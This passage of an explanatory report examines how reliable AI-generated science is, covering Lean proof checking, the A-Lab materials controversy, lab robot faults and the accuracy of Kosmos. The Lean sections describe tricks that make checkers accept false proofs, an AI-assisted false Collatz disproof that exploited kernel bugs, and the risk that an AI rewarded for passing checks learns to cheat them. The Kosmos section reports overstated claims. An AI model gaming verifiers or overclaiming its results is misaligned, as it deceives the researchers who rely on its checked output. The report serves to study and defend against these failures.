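The published figures for the Lean code are easy to confuse. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with at least some Lean code. The 42% given earlier is the share of the 372 results that had complete Lean proofs. Buzzard's count of 290 would be 78% of the results. This is higher than 42% probably because many results had only partial code, though OpenAI may also have added code before he counted.

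None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. All three were withdrawn because of the same sign error, which Lean would have exposed if someone had formalised the faulty step. But because there was only one error, and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable.

Buzzard tells readers to ask four questions about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

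1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

He had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet carried out all of them. Even the second test can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

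Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. But AI agents compared the files with the website's text and found 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved. The site corrected them. Two of the files had also stopped compiling under newer versions of Lean.

### Wrong definitions, gaps and added axioms

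A statement can look right and still mean something else, because its meaning depends on the definitions behind it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one line of code can make Lean treat the plus sign as multiplication. The theorem `1 + 0 = 0` then passes the build and the `#print axioms` test. The kernel correctly accepts it, because the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0.

Rute's example is a deliberate trick, but honest mistakes can be just as hard to see when the definitions are long. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's main library, Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines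 of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem harder to prove. A definition so loose that it covered every group would make the classification trivial, and the system could still prove it.

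Gaps and added axioms are easier to find. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the rest of the code will compile. An author can also declare a new axiom, even a false one. Both appear in the output of `#print axioms`, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to accept a proof only if it lists no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a pseudonymous author, Sonny, tested several of these tricks with seven tiny files, six that used a trick and one that didn't. Five of the six appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other stated that 1 is a prime number. All seven files built successfully. The axiom test exposed two of the tricks, and rerunning the proof through the kernel exposed a third, which had bypassed it. The other three passed every automated check, including a second kernel, and Sonny could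 detect them only by reading the statements and definitions.

A tool called comparator reduces how much people have to read. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the AI's code proves that statement using only the permitted axioms. The person has to read the statement and its definitions carefully but can leave the proof to the computer. If the task also asks the AI to supply a definition, another verifier, possibly human, must check it, according to Lean's documentation.

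### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written by Chris Bailey. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel.

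*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains the bug. Lean users can define a type of object by listing the ways to build one, and these definitions can be nested. A tree, for example, might contain a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested definition, the kernel creates a helper type. If the type used for nesting had a parameter that played no part in building its objects, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it.

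An author could hide an invalid expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's standard contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug let an author "prove" any theorem. It was a programming mistake and did not reveal a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

De Moura doesn't name any genuine theorem that the bug affected, but he also doesn't report a systematic recheck of older proofs. Ordinary work was unlikely to trigger the bug because Lean's usual front end rejects the invalid expression, so the code had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

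Nanoda missed the false proof because of an unrelated bug. It checked the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, but failed to verify a name inside that expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar had used a slightly older version. The proof matched both bugs exactly. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

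A security notice from Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". AIs can also help find kernel bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering a separate one, which the developers fixed on 22 July. Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in Lean's text-handling code to make check marks appear beside a short, nonsensical proof.

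How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes proofs by the user, by someone the user trusts, and by someone trying to trick the user. An AI system that earns rewards whenever Lean accepts its code probably belongs in the last group, even if nobody intended it to cheat.

### Independent checkers

Lean stores each proof in a form that other programs can recheck. In principle, a false proof would have to pass several separately written kernels. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that storing the proofs is worth the memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after the Collatz episode, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

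Two days later de Moura reported some evidence on the other side, which was that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson could still be right about proofs that people had published in earnest. Even in the Collatz case, the second kernel made cheating harder, because the proof had to exploit two bugs instead of one, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

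Independent kernels can share mistakes if their authors copy from one another. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its code for nested definitions was adapted directly from the official version.

Since October 2026, Lean has included four additional kernels, which users can run with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind it is consistent.

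This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also make that program unreliable. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same fault is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

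De Moura reports that the current method of rechecking doesn't scale to the largest proofs, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines, or another recent project with more than 50 million. Extra kernels also can't show that a statement is the right one, because all of them would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### What formal checking achieved in 2026

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and filled about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system generated 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Another company, Math Inc., formalised the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, which it later cut to about 200,000. Mathematicians already had prose proofs of both Fermat's Last Theorem and the 24-dimensional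 result, and the achievement was to remove nearly all doubt about their steps.

In September OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The result was that a solution can break down in finite time ("blow up") when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. Even if they are right, the theorem holds as long as the Lean statement expresses it correctly. But the Lean proof would not verify the prose proof, and a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the prose proof's steps would still have to check it.

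Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, as a perfectly faithful translator would have to. We can't infer from this worst-case limit how often good translators fail on ordinary papers.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical conditions can all be true at once. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that a machine-checked Lean proof accompanied the result, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Mathematicians could then check the refutation by reading a simpler proof as well as by running the code.

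## Self-driving chemistry laboratories

A laboratory that tries to make a new material has to identify what it made, usually from an indirect measurement. In a self-driving laboratory, software both chooses the experiments and identifies the product, so a wrong identification can go straight into the results.

The best-documented case is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by chemists from Princeton University and University College London, concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature*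 published a correction to the 2023 paper in January 2026.

### How A-Lab works

The Berkeley team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. It looked for predicted compounds with no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 crystals. Each target also had to be calculated to be stable, or very nearly so. A compound is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds.

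For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients by adapting recipes for similar known materials. For magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, it took a recipe for barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model set the heating temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes.

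Software used the X-ray measurement to estimate which crystals the powder contained and in what proportions. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab moved on to the next target. Otherwise, a planning algorithm proposed a recipe that might avoid the unwanted compounds that had formed along the way.

This worked well for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. The early recipes produced two simpler phosphates, which release almost no energy when they combine into the target. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate compound, which releases about ten times as much energy when it reacts to form the target, and the target then made up 75% of the product. But the algorithm can only learn from a failed attempt if the software has correctly identified what that attempt produced.

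### Reading an X-ray pattern

The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. When X-rays hit the crystal, each layer reflects a small part of the beam, and at certain angles the reflections reinforce one another. If d is the distance after which the layers repeat and λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, the first such angle θ satisfies Bragg's law:

2d sin θ = λ

A detector records a peak at each of these angles. The peak positions give the distances between layers. The peak heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so the measurement gives a single graph in which peaks from different compounds can overlap.

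Chemists usually interpret the graph with a method called Rietveld refinement. They guess which crystals are present, calculate the pattern this mixture should produce, and adjust details such as the layer spacings and proportions until the calculated curve matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match doesn't prove the guess was right, because a different mixture might match equally well.

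A single score for the mismatch can also be misleading. Leeman and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the score as much as a missing peak. The wrong shape may hardly matter, while the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

A-Lab used a neural network to predict which crystals were present and a second program to do the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they trained the second program by rewarding it for reducing the mismatch score in few steps. They trained it on eight patterns from samples of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others. It estimated the proportions in those mixtures fairly accurately, but this was a narrow test for software that would have to analyze products spanning dozens of elements.

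### The same atoms in a different order

The stability calculations assign every atom a definite site. In many real crystals, two kinds of atom share a set of sites more or less at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. About half of the entries in the ICSD have some form of disorder. A predicted crystal can therefore have the same formula and framework of sites as a known one, and differ only in that its atoms are ordered.

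X-rays can sometimes distinguish the two, as with Mg₃NiO₄, one of A-Lab's reported products. The predicted crystal has the structure of table salt, with oxygen in place of chlorine, and magnesium and nickel in place of sodium. Layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium, so the arrangement repeats every two layers, or about 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

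The usual copper X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183 and θ is about 10.6°. Chemists plot twice this angle, so the predicted crystal should have a peak at about 21.1°. In the disordered version, a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer are nickel, on average, so the layers are all alike and the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel out at this angle.

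A-Lab's pattern had no peak there. Leeman and colleagues also found that the Berkeley team had used the structure file for the disordered version in the refinement, although the paper claimed the ordered one. The size of the repeating unit also suggested a disordered structure. It shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms should have. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades, and the Berkeley team's corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper that covers this exact composition.

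Often the difference is much harder to see. Another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, contains tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so sorting them into separate sites barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's measurement with tin oxide and a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1986. The pattern doesn't rule out the predicted crystal, but it gives no reason to prefer a new material to a known one.

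### What the reanalysis found

Soon after the A-Lab paper appeared, Robert Palgrave of University College London posted on X about problems with it, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed that they analyse it more fully together. They and their colleagues worked from the published graphs instead of the original measurement files, tracing each graph with software and reconstructing the measured pattern by adding the plotted mismatch to the calculated curve. They acknowledge that this lowered the quality of the data and don't present their refinements as definitive.

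The Berkeley team had classed 36 compounds as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. Two of these, including Mg₃NiO₄, had needed human help. Another seven were partial successes. The headline figure of 41 included the partial successes but not the two that needed help. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 full successes:

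| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order, although a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| Calculated pattern a very poor match for the measured one | 18 |
| Refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

Some compounds had more than one error, and the supposed Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had three. Its calculated pattern left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two leftover ingredients.

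They accepted that A-Lab had probably made three of the 43 compounds as predicted, or 5% of the 58 targets. All three were already in the literature. The most convincing was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate for which the planning algorithm had found a better route. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the Berkeley team had submitted its paper. So A-Lab seems to have made a compound that was unknown when the team began, though others reported it first.

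### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder posted additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds, but conceded, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best or average human could do. That is a reasonable defence of a demonstration with imperfect software, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which needs the same evidence whether a person or a machine does the analysis.

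*Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. The correction changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The team said they had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They also refined the patterns for the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis.

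The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. These 36 compounds differ from the 36 in the table above because the corrected figure includes partial successes and leaves out the two compounds that needed human help.

The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered crystal or a partially disordered version. Much of the remaining disagreement is about this definition. Leeman and colleagues reject it because disorder can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to a magnet or speeds up a reaction. By the Berkeley team's count, 4 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes (10%) lacked adequate evidence, compared with at least 40 of 43 (93%) by their critics' count.

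The critics were right about novelty, and the correction concedes this. They also showed that in most cases the published analysis could not establish what A-Lab had made. Their criticism does not rule out that A-Lab made something with the right composition and framework, and the later refinements by hand are fairly good evidence that it often did. The results might be useful to a chemist who wants a recipe for such a compound, but they provide little evidence about whether the predicted ordered crystals exist.

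The corrected supplement gives another reason to doubt the original 71%. It lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. The team had reported that A-Lab made 36 of those 44 (82%), but only 4 of the 13 for which the team found no earlier report (31%). Leeman and colleagues had judged the refinements for three of those four too poor to count as evidence. The sample of 13 is small, and some of the listed compositions are only loosely related to the targets. Still, A-Lab's success rate would probably be much lower for really unfamiliar compounds.

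### Which checks worked

The A-Lab results passed several checks before publication, including a comparison of the targets with databases and collections of published recipes. That comparison missed many known materials, partly because the Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, so a target could look new even though chemists had already made the disordered version.

People also looked at some of the X-ray patterns. When the automated refinement gave a poor match and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted the synthesis as a success if that version fitted. Noticing the disorder could have led them to search for a known disordered compound, but they still presented the results as new. *Nature*'s reviewers accepted the paper.

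Review by specialists in this kind of chemistry, after publication, was the check that worked. Doubts emerged within days, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. The specialists examined whether known materials could explain each pattern, which no one could tell from the mismatch scores A-Lab reported. They could do this only because the Berkeley team had published graphs of the patterns.

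Such a review is hard to repeat for every batch of results. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyse each sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. They recommend comparing ordered and disordered models, and measuring a product's chemical composition as well as its X-ray pattern. Neutron beams can show how the atoms are arranged for some pairs of metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

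Corrections also take time to reach readers. The abstract of the A-Lab paper in the PubMed Central archive has the corrected figures, but a summary line below it still credits A-Lab with "41 novel compounds". *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on monitoring laboratory robots, appeared six months after the correction and still gives the success rate as 41 out of 58.

### Disorder in GNoME's predictions

Overlooked disorder may affect far more predictions than the few dozen that A-Lab tested. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had predicted about 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of which the company described as stable. Leeman and colleagues noted that the GNoME paper did not mention compositional disorder. According to Silicon Republic, another group of researchers found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, while DeepMind stood by its claims.

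*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common the problem is by using machine learning to predict which crystals are likely to be disordered. Such models learn from experimental structures which combinations of elements tend to share sites, and researchers can then apply them to databases of predicted crystals. The results suggest that most of GNoME's structures are prone to disorder. The University of Bayreuth, where one of the researchers works, warned that the vast majority of materials in the database could have markedly different properties from those predicted.

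These estimates are themselves predictions, and nobody has tested most of the crystals in a laboratory. A more direct comparison gives a much lower figure. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) searched for known disordered versions of 50,000 GNoME structures and found matches for 0.73%. The search could find only disordered versions that somebody had already made and recorded in a database, so the researchers treat 0.73% as a minimum. When they inspected GNoME structures by hand, they found plausible disordered relatives for many more.

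The same search found matches for 14.2% of the structures from MiAD and 12.6% of those from ADiT, two newer AI systems. A system that stays closer to known chemistry will produce more structures that have a related known structure to match, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the two systems' predictions are less reliable than GNoME's.

*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identifies 17 structures predicted by GNoME that chemists had recently made. This doesn't give a success rate, because we don't know how many of GNoME's other structures chemists tried and failed to make.

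A model that predicts disorder could help laboratories choose their targets. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) recommends using such a model to flag ordered predictions that need caution, so that researchers can run more detailed calculations on them. For A-Lab's targets, a warning like this could have prompted the team to look for known disordered versions before starting synthesis.

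### Laboratories that measure their goal directly

Many self-driving laboratories have an easier task than identifying a new crystal. *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (NC State, June 2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for combinations that work faster and more selectively. The laboratory can measure how quickly a reaction runs and what it produces without knowing exactly how the atoms in the catalyst are arranged. Laboratory tests of AI-proposed drugs and proteins can have the same advantage when they measure the desired effect directly.

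If the software wrongly predicts that a recipe will double the yield, the next measurement will usually reveal the error, and the mistake wastes only one trial. A-Lab's software could repeat a mistake without any such warning, because the same program that misidentified one pattern would also analyze the next.

But direct measurement doesn't remove every source of error. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 recipes once each, all with a true yield of 50%, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the highest measured yield will be about 55.5%, although that recipe is no better than the others. Rerunning it several times would expose the mistake, as long as the laboratory reports the average of only the new runs.

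Repeating an experiment helps less if the equipment has changed in the meantime. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review, lists instrument drift, ageing chemicals and overconfident model predictions among the causes of failure. It concludes that reproducibility and robustness are among the main bottlenecks, and that benchmarks should reward them more than high scores under ideal conditions. A simple precaution is to measure a reference sample at regular intervals, since a change in its result would suggest that the equipment has drifted.

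### Robot faults that stop the work, and faults that don't

A-Lab's robots were more reliable than its analysis. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, faults interrupted about 3.9% of operations, and the rate generally fell. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of these faults. The lab lost about 0.5% of the samples to broken crucibles. These faults were unlikely to produce a false result, because the affected task stopped until a person dealt with the problem.

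A fault that nobody notices is more dangerous. *AEGIS* describes two ways this can happen. Instructions can be valid code but make no sense as an experiment, or the robot can fail to carry out a step without recording an error. If a robot dispenses too little of a chemical, for example, the laboratory may still get a plausible measurement. The software then uses that measurement to choose later experiments, so one bad sample can affect many of them.

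Most robots in these laboratories cannot detect such a fault as it happens, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). LIRA inspects the robot's work with a camera and an AI model that interprets images, so the robot can adjust. Recovering from a fault is harder than detecting it, and *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews LIRA among other systems, calls robust recovery "still immature".

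*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes software that decides when to restart a failed experiment and when to call for help. Most unexpected faults are temporary, such as a sensor that took too long to respond, so the software restarts the experiment by default. It doesn't restart after a fault that would recur, such as an impossible recipe. If the same fault happens twice in a row, a person has to step in. These rules prevent endless retries, but they apply only when the system detects a fault, so an underfilled sample that went unnoticed would not trigger them.

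AI models that look for faults also need examples of them, but *LabRobFail* (2026) explains that current systems have learned mostly from successful runs and from too few laboratory failures. It introduces a simulator, a collection of failures, and a benchmark that tests whether a model can detect a fault, locate it, judge its severity and plan a correction. A simulator can produce many failures safely, but a model that recognises them there may still miss faults in a real laboratory.

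Researchers could measure the miss rate by causing faults on purpose, much as Litvak planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes tests in which containers are out of place, a robot's grip slips, equipment overheats or communication fails. The tests would compare how well different systems stop safely, retry or return to an earlier step. Researchers could also measure the false-alarm rate by running the same procedures without planted faults.

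## Automated hypothesis generation and data analysis

AI systems that read papers and analyse data produce both proposals and findings. A proposal is an idea to test, such as that a glaucoma drug might also slow another eye disease. A finding is a claim that the data already show something, such as that patients who took the drug kept their sight for longer. If a proposal is wrong, a failed experiment will usually reveal that, but a wrong finding can go straight into a report because the analysis that produced it was supposed to be the test.

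The share of proposals that fail is not an error rate. Suppose an AI system designs 1,000 proteins, each meant to bind to a particular target, and 110 of them do. Nobody will mistake the other 890 for working designs as long as a laboratory test identifies them.

Errors in the test matter more. If the test wrongly registered binding for 1% of the proteins that don't bind, about 9 of the roughly 119 apparent successes, or 8%, would be false.

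### How accurate Kosmos's statements are

Kosmos, a system released in November 2025 by Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-off from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, mostly produces findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours in cycles of up to ten tasks, some searching the literature and others writing and running analysis code. It saves summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

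To measure accuracy, the company asked outside scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists checked statements about the data by doing their own analysis without seeing Kosmos's code, and statements about the literature by looking for papers that supported or contradicted them. For interpretations, which combined results into a conclusion, they judged whether the inference was reasonable. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

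| Type of statement | Rated | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at this rate about five of them would be wrong. The figure for interpretations has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 35% to 80%, because the sample was so small.

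In the study of cooling in mice, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brain. The evaluator rejected this statement, finding that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice and that the real correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Anyone who reran the analysis correctly would find this mistake.

The other statement was an interpretation. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm. Kosmos inferred that the brain was remodelling its membranes to adapt to the cold. The evaluator objected that the untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell in between, and that such a small shift might have no effect on the membranes. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this problem, because the percentages could all be right.

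Mitchener and colleagues think interpretation did worst because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. Their evaluators also noticed that it made excessively strong claims. In the company's announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) add that the system often goes down "rabbit holes", and that longer runs make this more likely. Interpretation probably also suffers because Kosmos gets less feedback on its reasoning than on its code. Faulty code often produces an error message, but an overstated conclusion doesn't.

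The 57.9% figure may overstate how often interpretations are correct, because the company told evaluators to assume that the results behind each one were correct. If an interpretation depends on a single data statement, and errors in the two are independent, both would be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

Kosmos's makers also ran the evaluation. They chose the three reports and wrote the instructions. When evaluators marked statements "unsure", the makers clarified some of them and then asked for a definite verdict. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure whether Kosmos chose the right analyses.

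### An outside test with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public data on radiation biology. They compared each one with a null model, which shows what results to expect if the hypothesis is false. To test a claim that certain genes predicted an outcome, they checked how often randomly chosen genes from the same data predicted it equally well.

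| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down a group of genes | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
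| Twelve genes predict which prostate cancers return sooner | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes, judged by size of effect | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the first hypothesis false. They counted OGT and CDO1 as one hypothesis with mixed results and considered CDO1 the only well-supported discovery. They called the twelve-gene signature plausible but uncertain.

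The signature shows why a null model is useful. Its concordance, the share of patient pairs that the score puts in the right order, was a modest 0.613, where guessing would give 0.5. The hazard ratio means that each one-point rise in the score went with 2.46 times the risk of recurrence at any given time. A standard test gave this effect a p-value of 0.007, meaning that an effect at least this large would appear only 0.7% of the time if the score had no relation to recurrence. However, more than a third of random twelve-gene sets had an effect at least as large. Many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so a random set can partly predict recurrence without revealing anything new.

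The verdict on DNA repair is too strong. The dataset had complete results for only four cell types, and with four points even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. The data therefore can neither establish nor refute Kosmos's claim.

The verdict on CDO1 also calls for some caution. If 0.39% of the about 20,000 human protein-coding genes do as well as CDO1, that is nearly 80 genes, and a system that searched them all would almost certainly find one. Kosmos also drew on the literature, which may have given it a better reason to pick CDO1. But Nusrat and Nusrat tested the claim on the same data Kosmos had used to generate it, and new data would be a much better test.

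### Why testing many hypotheses produces false findings

Suppose an AI system generates 200 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and tests each one with a method that detects 80% of true effects and has a 5% false positive rate. On average, 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and 9.5 of the 190 false ones will pass, so about 54% of the hits will be wrong.

In the terms used for other checks, this test has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Most of its positive results are wrong because so few of the hypotheses were true. AI systems can generate hypotheses with very little effort, and if most of the extra ones are unlikely to be true, a larger share of the positive results will be false.

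An average Kosmos run launches 166 data-analysis jobs. In one of its published discoveries, Kosmos looked for proteins that might control five genes near a DNA variant linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. It had 12 candidates, and one of them, ATF3, had a p-value of 0.042. If Kosmos ran 12 independent tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, there was a 46% chance that at least one would reach the 5% threshold by luck.

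Mitchener and colleagues cite independent data linking the variant to SSR1, one of the genes, and linking SSR1 to diabetes. This makes part of the proposed mechanism more credible but doesn't confirm the role of ATF3.

Readers can correct for multiple testing only if they know how many tests the system ran. Reports that list only the positive results omit this number, and papers by AI scientist systems have the same problem.

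### POPPER's sequential tests

Multiple testing can also mislead a researcher who has only one hypothesis, because repeatedly testing it in new ways will probably produce a significant result eventually. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system designed to prevent this. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses.

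POPPER starts with the null hypothesis, which is that the proposed effect doesn't exist, and looks for evidence against it. One AI agent designs a test. It can see how the data are organised but not the data themselves, so it can't choose a test based on the result. A language model then discards tests that have too little bearing on the hypothesis. Another agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.

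POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. In the published example, the conversion is e = 1/(2√p), so a small p-value gives a large e-value. To limit the miss rate to 10%, POPPER accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 10.

POPPER's e-values work like payouts from a series of fair bets. If the effect doesn't exist, each e-value averages at most 1, so a gambler who staked $1 and kept reinvesting the winnings would not expect to make money. The chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most one in ten, however many bets the gambler places. POPPER can therefore stop testing whenever it has enough evidence and still keep its false-positive rate at or below 10%.

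Huang and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use for signalling:

| Test | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Do the relevant proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does the activity of the genes rise and fall together across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity affect the interleukin-2 pathway? | No result | |
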